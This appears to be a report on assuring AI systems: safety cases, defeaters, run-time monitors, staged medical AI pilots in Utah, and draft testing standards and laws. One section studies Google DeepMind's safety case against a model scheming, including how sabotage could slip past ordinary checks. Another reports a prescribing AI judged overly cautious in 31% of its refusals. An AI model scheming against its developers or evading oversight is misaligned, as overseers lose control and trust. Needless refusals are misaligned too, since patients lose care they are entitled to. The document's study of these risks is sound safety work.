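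The objection does show that a full theory is unnecessary when the product is stable, its use is narrow and its failures are visible. A sepsis alarm that a hospital leaves unchanged can come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent that remembers its work and takes on whatever task a user gives it does not. The National Academies note that flight became possible because the Wright brothers accepted more risk than today's passengers would. But the brothers were mainly risking their own lives, while a patient may not know that an AI system is involved in their care.

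### Unfinished theory and lasting limits

Whether to wait for a theory depends on whether research could supply it. Researchers may yet develop much of what is missing. No known result rules out a coverage score that predicts failures in service, a way to tell which behaviours an update has changed, or a usable measure of uncertainty for complex predictions.

Other limits will remain. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest failure-rate requirements, and there is probably no fast way to verify every possible network. The bridge authority will also still have to decide what it needs from a drone, because no theory can determine that.

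Test results alone also cannot show how a system will handle cases unlike those in the test. Software that warns of unfamiliar inputs does not solve this problem. According to the National Academies, such software depends on the training data varying in all the important ways that new cases will, and nobody can check this before deployment.

Research can still make such a limit less damaging by showing which assumption would be enough. The National Academies ask, for instance, whether engineers could put a bound on how much the conditions will change. Suppose the detector misses 4% of cracks in the test, and at most 3% of the cracks on the authority's bridges are of kinds the test did not represent. Even if the detector misses all of those, its overall miss rate will be at most

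$$0.97\times0.04+0.03\approx 6.9\%$$

apart from sampling error. The authority would have to justify the 3% from what it knows about its bridges, because the detector's test results contain no information about it.

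## Assurance cases and run-time safeguards: acting on incomplete evidence

To use its 3% bound, the bridge authority must combine a test result with what it knows about its bridges. An assurance case sets out this kind of reasoning in writing. It consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

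The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to neglect. Richard and colleagues call it the weak link for AI agents, because a team can have a clear claim and sound test results without showing that the system in service resembles the one it tested.

### A case for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to rate how urgently each patient in its emergency department needs a doctor. The hospital will accept it if it underrates at most 2% of urgent patients. The developer runs it on notes that triage nurses wrote about 1,000 urgent patients in the past, and it underrates 10 of them. A first draft of the assurance case might look like this:

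| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The assistant is safe to use for everyone who arrives | All three steps below |
| Step 1 | It underrates at most 2% of urgent patients when it reads nurses' notes | The test: 10 of 1,000, so the true rate is probably below 1.7% |
| Step 2 | **It does equally well when patients type in their own symptoms** | **None** |
| Step 3 | Nurses notice wrong ratings and correct them in time | A two-week trial with the department's nurses |

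The hospital plans to give patients a tablet, but the developer tested the assistant only on notes written by nurses, who know which details matter. In the study of 1,298 people using chatbots, some participants left out important symptoms. Even good test results therefore do not support step 2.

The hospital could run a new test with patients, or it could narrow the claim to fit the evidence it has: "The tested version of the assistant is safe to use on notes that a triage nurse has written about an adult." (The 1,000 patients were all adults.) The narrower claim makes step 2 unnecessary, but it also makes the assistant less useful because a nurse still has to interview every patient.

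### UL 4600 and a driverless truck

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, applies this method to driverless vehicles. The developer must write a safety case that addresses long lists of possible problems, and an independent assessor checks it. The developer must also choose measurements that will show whether the assumptions in the case still hold once the vehicles are on the road. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or a minimum number of test miles.

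Aurora, a US company that develops driverless trucks, published the outline of such a case in 2021. Its main claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five narrower claims support it: that the trucks are safe in normal driving, that they are safe when something breaks, that they can cope with misuse and unavoidable events, that Aurora finds and fixes safety problems, and that the company is trustworthy. Road tests cannot establish the last two, which are about the company, but the credibility of road test results depends on the company that reports them.

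In spring 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for one route, Dallas to Houston, and began hauling freight there with nobody in the cab. At first the trucks drove only by day and in good weather, a narrow operational design domain. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said its safety case showed the observer was unnecessary. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because Aurora had published its claims without most of the evidence.

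### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their most capable models. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Let $H$ be severe harm from scheming, $S$ the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and $A$ sufficient situational awareness, meaning knowledge of the model's own circumstances. The argument has two premises:

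$$H\Rightarrow(S\land A)\qquad\qquad \neg S\lor\neg A$$

If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the model cannot cause severe harm. This argument is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. Google DeepMind used tests to support the claim that the model lacks at least one of the abilities, and relied on earlier literature and its own threat analysis for the claim that severe harm requires both.

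*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined the case for about one day a week over three months. They praised its explicit structure but challenged the premise that harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure involved stealth, so a model that got one bad change past ordinary checks might not need much stealth to cause harm.

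The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection. The Knight Capital one is weaker, because the losses fell below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. Both events were accidents, so although they show how much damage one change can do, they don't show how often checks would miss deliberate sabotage. Even so, Google DeepMind had offered little beyond an analogy with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually kept from sabotaging their companies.

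Other problems concerned the claim's scope. The case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear how long the argument would stay valid. It relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which the developer is working to increase because it makes the model more useful.

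Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that safety cases for frontier models rely mostly on tests of the finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash. Much of that design evidence does not exist for a learned model. But developers do make choices that a safety case could justify, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a training method that makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow.

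### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. One defeater for the narrowed triage case is that nurses may write shorter notes once they know the assistant will read them, so the notes in use would differ from those in the test. The hospital could check this by comparing notes from before and after launch.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter form of assurance case, recommends recording each defeater in the case along with how it was handled. Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until the team has refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that one unresolved defeater at the bottom of a case leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the main one. The doubt about shorter notes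 would therefore leave the triage case's main claim unsupported until the team refuted or accepted that doubt.

This rule makes it tempting to dismiss defeaters too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a standard record of each defeater's possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reason for any dismissal, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning later.

### Can a whole case have a confidence level?

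A regulator who tolerates one fatal accident in a million trips can hardly compare that limit with a case whose authors call their confidence "adequate". Some researchers therefore want to calculate a number for the whole case. Suppose the argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and the engineers are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, their confidence that all ten hold is

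$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$$

If an argument depends on ten steps, each with a 95% chance of holding, the probability that they all hold is about 60% when the doubts are independent, 50% when they never occur together, and 95% when they always do. Engineers seldom know which is closest to the truth. The result also depends on how finely they divide the argument, since people who write "95%" beside every step will get a lower figure from 20 small steps than from five large ones. Even if 60% is correct, it is the probability that the argument is sound, and the system might still be safe for reasons outside the argument.

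An alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that the team has resolved nine of the ten defeaters it identified. But a team that searched less thoroughly, found only three and resolved them all would get 3|3, which looks better. The count also doesn't show how serious the remaining defeater is.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, though they use subjective probabilities to judge how strongly a piece of evidence supports a particular claim. Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case tried this and found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful. *Defeater Cards* also warns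 that authors can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is. Numbers are most useful for steps that somebody has measured, as with the 1.7% in the triage case. A single figure for the whole case would mix that measurement with guesses.

### Writing the conclusion first

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect evidence for it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. Safety engineers call such a document "paper safety".

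An AI developer has a similar incentive, since it wants to release the model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests treating a safety case author's personal bias as a defeater, but biased authors are poorly placed to judge their own bias. There are three better remedies.

One is independent review. Reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's case and found problems that affected which conclusions the case could support, even though they had little contact with the company. They could not check everything because they had no description of the complete system, including which tools the model could use. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, which serve a similar purpose.

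Another remedy is to require counter-arguments. The reviewers wrote three short cases for the opposite conclusion. Some AI researchers propose that a separate team should always write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers have already considered risk cases and that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence rejected them. This objection is a reason for caution, but it applies less to defeaters, which are counter-arguments within a single case.

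The third remedy is to state in advance when the claim lapses. Besides setting an expiry date, the hospital could check 200 urgent patients a month and suspend the assistant if it underrated the urgency of six or more. If the true error rate were still 1%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of months. If the rate had risen to 5%, the check would trigger one in 94% of months. Setting the limit before the launch makes it harder to explain away a bad month.

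There is little evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that their benefits include clearer communication and earlier discovery of problems, and that they take a lot of time, but these claims are expert opinion. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, which uses interviews and a scoring guide, on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also asked six experts for their views. They found problems specific to each system but did not compare decisions made with and without the method.

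The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is some evidence that a written argument helps outsiders find weak premises. With only a table of test scores, the reviewers would not have known that the company's conclusion depended on a claim about stealth. It is unknown whether the review changed any decision. The Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can make matters worse by giving people false confidence.

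### Run-time assurance

An assurance case is easier to make if safety does not depend on the learned model. In run-time assurance, a complex controller, such as a learned model, runs the system until a simple monitor detects that a limit is near, and then a trusted backup takes over. Engineers can test the monitor and the backup thoroughly, or even prove them correct, without understanding the controller.

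Suppose a learned controller is flying an aircraft that must never go below a minimum height. The backup levels the wings and pulls up. It takes $\tau$ seconds to respond and then reduces the rate of descent $v$ by $a$ metres per second every second. During the recovery the aircraft loses a height of

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The monitor must take control before the aircraft is this close to its minimum height. With $\tau=0.5$ and $a=30$, the margin is about 217 metres for a descent at 100 metres per second, and about 767 metres at 200. The calculation does not depend on how well the controller works. It assumes that the altimeter is accurate and that the aircraft can always pull up this hard, which it cannot do if it is flying too slowly.

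The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, shows how this works in practice. Learned models first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 one flew it in simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. The X-62A's computer disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft goes outside set flight limits. A safety pilot on board then takes over with the aircraft's ordinary controls. The pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but did not need to during the dogfights.

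The team made 21 test flights in that period and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. The 21 flights without an accident provide almost no evidence about the AI pilot. Even if the software had stayed the same, they would support only a claim that the accident rate is below 13% per flight. The safeguards did not have to change with the AI, so evidence about them kept accumulating. The operational F-16 has a comparable safeguard against hitting the ground, which has saved more than ten pilots since 2014.

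The X-62A tested the method only partly, because the backup was a highly trained person. A drone without a pilot needs an automatic backup. The Department of Defense also warns that the limits may be hard to define when many quantities interact, and hard to check quickly enough. In a dogfight, for example, the safe distance depends on what the other pilot does next.

Language tasks are much less suitable, for several reasons:

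- **There is no distance to measure.** Height falls continuously, so a monitor can act before the aircraft reaches the limit. A single word can turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice.
- **The monitor would not be simple.** Only another learned model could judge whether an arbitrary answer is harmful, and nobody can verify that model either.
- **There may be no safe fallback.** A chatbot can refuse to answer, but for someone who describes the symptoms of a heart attack, a refusal may be the most dangerous response.

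The method still works for the parts of a language system that have measurable limits. A one-line rule can send any patient with a blood oxygen level below 90% straight to a nurse, whatever the triage assistant concludes. Ordinary software can also stop an agent from deleting files or spending more than a set amount. Such rules don't protect a patient with normal oxygen whose symptoms the assistant has misunderstood.

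### Staged release in Utah

If no monitor can detect a bad decision, people can check the decisions, at least while there are few of them. In a staged release, the operator starts with a few users, supervises the system closely, and expands only if the results are good. This provides evidence from real use while limiting how many people a fault can harm.

In autumn 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

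1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The pilot also limits how much harm one mistake can do. It covers only adults, excludes severe acne and allows only topical treatments, which the system picks from a preapproved list. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, says that the state does not endorse the technology, and forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm.

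How much the first two stages can reveal depends on how common the mistakes are. The table assumes that the physicians recognise every harmful prescription.

| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 patients | Chance in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The stages should therefore expose common faults before the system reaches many people, but they will probably miss rare ones. This may be acceptable for a mild skin treatment, but the same numbers would be far too small for a drug that can kill.

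Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. Agreement is an imperfect oracle, because a physician who sees only the photographs and answers the system collected may make the same mistake as the system.

An earlier pilot in Utah shows how hard such figures are to interpret. In it, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians check its decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those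 recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so the extra review could raise the figure but never lower it. A fairer check would also have given the second physician some of the approved renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

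Physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals to be overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the 91% would not apply to the adjusted system, which could approve renewals that the tested one would have refused.

Staged release also needs somebody with the authority to stop it. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it began, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. State officials let the pilot continue and later set up a joint working group with the board. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so it is still unresolved whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

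## Interim guidelines and standards: what they ask and how they are used

The patient numbers in Nolla Health's pilot, 100 and then 500, come from an agreement between Utah and the company, not from a published standard. Most organisations that test AI are in a similar position and have to work from interim guidance, which experts write before the science is settled. Such guidance can define terms, set out the steps of an evaluation and the contents of the report, and assign responsibility for the result. It seldom sets a pass mark, because its writers would need good reason to believe that a system scoring above it will work in service.

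Guidance from an agency such as NIST is voluntary. Consensus standards, which companies, governments and researchers negotiate in committee, are also voluntary, but a customer can write them into a contract. A law binds everyone it covers, and laws often rely on standards for technical detail, which can make a voluntary standard almost compulsory.

### NIST's unfinished testing standard

NIST set up its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 because people kept telling it that AI standards were needed quickly and that too few kinds of expert took part in writing them. The process has four steps:

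1. NIST chooses a topic and publishes an outline for comment.
2. It writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
4. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, accepts it, the members negotiate the final text. At this point NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor.

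According to NIST, the testing standard completed the first step in July 2025 but was still an outline a year later, when the project's other document, on how to describe models and datasets to the public, was already a full draft. Dunietz's 2026 presentation, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, described the staff as still working on concrete text. Even a finished zero draft would only be a proposal to a committee.

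The outline rules out specific technical requirements because the field "is developing too rapidly". Much of it concerns reporting. Evaluators should state what they could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise, how long they are likely to hold, and why one objective took priority over another. Organisations should give evaluators enough money and independence. NIST also warns against defining a goal too narrowly. For example, a company that checks the security of its model but not of the servers around it has not shown that the system is secure.

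A drone manufacturer that followed this advice would tell the bridge authority which bridges were in its test photographs. The authority would still have to judge whether those bridges were similar enough to its own.

### TEVV-Athlon on a housing chatbot

NIST has moved faster with guidance on how to design an evaluation. Its TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own objectives. A city's housing office, for example, could use it to assess a chatbot meant to tell tenants whether they qualify for help with rent. NIST says the assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" that relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages.

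1. Articulate and organize. The office wants more eligible tenants to apply. It decides that the worst mistake is telling an eligible tenant "no", because that person will probably never apply and nobody will find out.
2. Define and construct. The office chooses a measure, the share of eligible tenants whom the chatbot wrongly turns away, and plans two events. In one, staff type in the facts from 300 old applications that the office approved. In the other, 40 tenants ask about their own situation, and a caseworker then works out the right answer for each.
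3. Apply and measure. The chatbot wrongly turns away 6 of the 300 old applicants, or 2%. Of the 40 tenants, 25 turn out to be eligible, and it turns away 4 of them, or 16%.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the staff read the conversations. They find that tenants left out facts that the old files contain, such as a recent job loss. The 16% is therefore closer to what the office should expect, but with only 25 eligible tenants the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

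The office can't determine from the stages whether 16% is acceptable. The chatbot would be an improvement if the office's telephone staff wrongly turn away 25% of eligible callers, but it would do harm if they turn away only 5%, so the office has to find out the staff's rate. It also has to decide how many tenants to recruit. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 210 eligible tenants. When the supplier updates the underlying model, the office must decide whether to repeat the whole exercise.

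Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this flexibility is valuable. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. He wants managers to ask what an evaluation proved and what it left out, instead of whether the system passed. He also welcomes the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it a target. For example, if the housing office paid its supplier for a low rate of wrong refusals, the supplier could meet the target with a chatbot that told everyone to apply.

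But flexibility also helps an organisation that wants to avoid finding problems. An office could complete all four stages using only the old applications, report 2%, and never watch a tenant use the chatbot. NIST recommends several complementary methods and real-world testing, according to Marks, but organisations don't have to follow this advice.

### ISO/IEC's series and European aviation guidance

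ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing a series of documents on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview, came out in 2025. Part 3 covers verification and validation. National standards bodies voted on its draft from July to September 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. The draft describes formal proofs, simulation and evaluation, and explicitly leaves the choice among them to the user.

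The ISO/IEC draft also uses the word "evaluation" differently from NIST. NIST's outline treats testing as one method of evaluation, while the ISO/IEC draft says evaluation "complements but does not involve testing", yet includes benchmarking, which fits NIST's definition of testing. A supplier working from one document and a customer working from the other could both say they had "evaluated" a model and mean different things. This is discouraging, because shared vocabulary is the easiest thing for interim guidance to provide. However, NIST intends to submit its text to the same international committee, which could settle the difference.

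European aviation guidance is more demanding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications based on that work. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It extends the V-model into a W, because engineers have to check a learned model twice. For a camera system that helps a pilot find the runway, the steps are roughly these:

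1. Engineers write requirements, including the operational design domain: which runways, what light and weather, what distances.
2. They collect images and show that the images cover that domain.
3. They train the model and verify it on separate data.
4. They convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, often with less precise arithmetic.
5. They verify the converted version, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour.
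6. They check that the complete system meets the original requirements.

EASA also asks applicants to calculate an upper limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data used to build it. For networks with millions of parameters, the classical formulas for this limit often give an error rate above 100%, which is uninformative. Applicants can instead use held-out images, but these give a useful limit only if they represent future flights. Each applicant must therefore answer a question that theory has not settled. This approach is stricter than leaving the question out, and it works best for narrow systems. The concept paper leaves reinforcement learning for later, as does the US defence manual.

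### When a law depends on missing standards

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A developer must test such a system against metrics and thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail.

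A developer that follows an officially recognised standard gains a legal presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Without a standard, the developer has to show by its own arguments that the system meets them. For some systems, standards also affect who may do the assessment. The maker of a system that identifies people by their faces may assess its own product if it has followed recognised standards, but if none exist, it must pay an outside body to do so.

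In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, up to a final deadline. EU lawmakers preferred fixed dates: December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

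The delay spares companies from building compliance systems around guesses that a later standard might contradict. It also leaves job applicants without the protection for another 16 months. Some of the delayed duties, such as keeping records of what a system did, hardly depend on a testing standard. Fixed dates are probably better than dates tied to the standards, because companies that sit on the drafting committees could otherwise postpone the law by working slowly. But if the standards are late again, developers and authorities will have to decide case by case what "appropriate" means.

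### What auditors would audit against

Three American states have laws for the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. They must also publish frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

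Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but safety auditors of frontier models have no finished testing standard to use. The obvious alternative is to compare the developer's conduct with its own published framework. California's law requires the framework to explain how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practice, but many of the standards for testing are still drafts.

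An audit against the developer's own framework is verification. Suppose a framework promises that five biologists will spend two weeks checking whether each new model gives dangerous help with viruses. An auditor can check contracts, dates and results to see whether this happened, but the audit does not establish whether two weeks is long enough. If the framework promises only "appropriate expert testing", almost any test complies, so a developer that promises little has an easier audit to pass. Publishing frameworks partly counteracts this, because critics can compare companies' promises.

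In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, a group supported by leading AI companies, asks NIST to separate testing during development from conformity assessment, which determines whether a product meets a standard. The distinction matters because developers test to find faults they can fix, and may learn most from a test that the model fails, while an assessor needs a procedure that would lead another assessor to the same verdict. Access to a company does not provide such a procedure, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out.

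The federal government has its own testing framework but has disclosed little of it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the group Protect Democracy sued to find out how agencies test frontier models. Officials use the framework to judge which models companies may release, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government handed over 132 pages of records, which Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, found very incomplete. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria, and developers and auditors can't build a common practice on criteria they can't read.

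### What 52 studies recommend

Much guidance on AI evaluation already exists. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) started with 748 documents, kept 52 from 2020 to 2025, and extracted 730 items from them. Two reviewers sorted each item by the stage or stages of work it concerned.

| Stage of an evaluation | Share of the 730 items |
|---|---|
| Reporting | 44% |
| Designing the test | 25% |
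| Setting scope and objectives | 24% |
| Metrics and scoring | 22% |
| Reliability and validity | 21% |
| Robustness and stress tests | 6% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 5% |

The documents agree most clearly on the order of work. Reuel and colleagues combined seven existing frameworks into five phases: designing, preparing, running, maintaining, and reporting the evaluation. The documents also agree on openness, since 78% of the items are meant to promote transparency or accountability, while 18% are meant to promote safety or prevent abuse. About a third of the items describe a difficulty or define a category without giving advice.

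There is little advice on what to do after release. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a NIST report on monitoring, which describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms as still at an early stage. Thirty-eight of the 52 documents address developers and only one addresses users, so an organisation like the housing office, which buys a model and must monitor it, gets little help.

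Disagreements in the advice are easier to see in responses to NIST's outline than in a count of topics, because two documents on metrics may recommend opposite things. NIST plans one framework for every type of AI, but the Frontier Model Forum wants separate guidance for general-purpose models. It points out that the inputs, outputs and risks of a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays are known well enough to write test requirements, but nobody can list those of a general-purpose model in advance. Hugging Face wants accepted thresholds for reliability and validity, which NIST has so far avoided setting. Reuel and colleagues designed their own reporting format to show readers what is missing without giving a grade.

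### Whether anyone follows the advice, and whether it helps

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether evaluators publish the few settings needed to repeat each test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length. They collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Results for agents never included the test's plan or limits.

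For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported on, developers had supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators had supplied 17% of them. Independent checks are also rare, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs studied. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether the models, the set-ups or chance caused the difference.

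These figures probably overstate the neglect somewhat. A developer may record a setting without publishing it, or publish it in a document that the automated collection missed, and some recent models don't let users choose a temperature. But even after a generous correction, evaluators would fall far short of following the most common advice, which is about reporting.

Evidence on whether guidance prevents failures is much scarcer. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, Julia Lane notes in a report for NIST that organisations often develop AI standards without any formal way to measure whether the standards build trust or whether people adopt them. She proposes setting out in advance how a standard is supposed to produce its effects, then checking each step with feedback from the people involved.

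It would be difficult to measure whether following a standard reduces failures. Suppose 2% of organisations using a certain kind of AI have a serious incident each year, and following a standard would halve that. A study would need about 2,300 organisations that follow the standard and 2,300 that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. The first organisations to adopt a standard are probably the careful ones, so they might have had fewer incidents anyway. They may also appear to have more incidents, because a standard that requires monitoring helps them discover failures that others miss. Randomly assigning start dates among organisations willing to adopt the standard would deal with the difference in carefulness, and having the same outsiders look for failures in both groups would help with the difference in detection.

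### For and against standardising early

Supporters of early standards want results that people can compare. If two vendors both call their models "robust" but measure robustness differently, a buyer learns little from the word. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, therefore asked NIST for a library of mathematically defined metrics and a common scale for the severity of flaws, which it suggested adapting from the system security experts use to score software vulnerabilities. Standards also make it harder to evade responsibility, because a company that skips a step everyone else performs has to explain why to customers, insurers and perhaps a court.

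TechNet's letter contains a tension, however, because it also praises NIST for not prescribing methods. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, similarly supports voluntary, industry-led standards but lists eight additions, including red teaming as a core activity and monitoring after deployment. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter, which has the same date, so the two letters should not count as independent opinions. The companies seem to want flexibility in general and firm rules on particular subjects. These two aims can be compatible, since a standard could require red teaming without saying how to do it, but such a standard would not make different companies' red-team results easier to compare.

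Critics of early standards fear that they will lock in current methods. SWE-bench Verified was a respected measure of coding ability for about 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it. An international standard often takes around three years to write, so a committee that had named the benchmark in its first draft could have published a requirement to use a broken test. Developers would have had to keep reporting the score, and some buyers would have trusted it because it was in a standard. As a partial remedy, Hugging Face sensibly suggests including criteria for retiring benchmarks and trying the standard out on existing evaluation platforms before finishing it.

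Checklist compliance, which worries Marks, is harder to prevent, because a company can meet almost any requirement that an auditor can check quickly without giving it much thought. Having a safety case did not ensure that the Nimrod's owners thought carefully about its risks. But the lack of a standard doesn't make companies think harder either. Evaluators have been free to choose what to report, and most have left out the settings needed to repeat their tests.

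The case for standardising early is therefore strongest for reporting. Evaluators already know which version of a model they ran, with what settings, on how many cases and how they chose those cases, and they can record this without any new theory. Some of those fields will go out of date, as temperature is already doing, but an obsolete field does little damage. For test methods, a short list that the committee reviews every year would be safer than a permanent requirement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In November 2026 the institute was still taking up new subjects, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was open for comments until February 22.

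Pass marks make sense for a few narrow systems, such as the pneumonia program, where experts agree on the right answer and can later check what happened to the patient. Nobody could defend a single pass mark for a general-purpose chatbot, and publishing one would mostly give developers a number to aim at.
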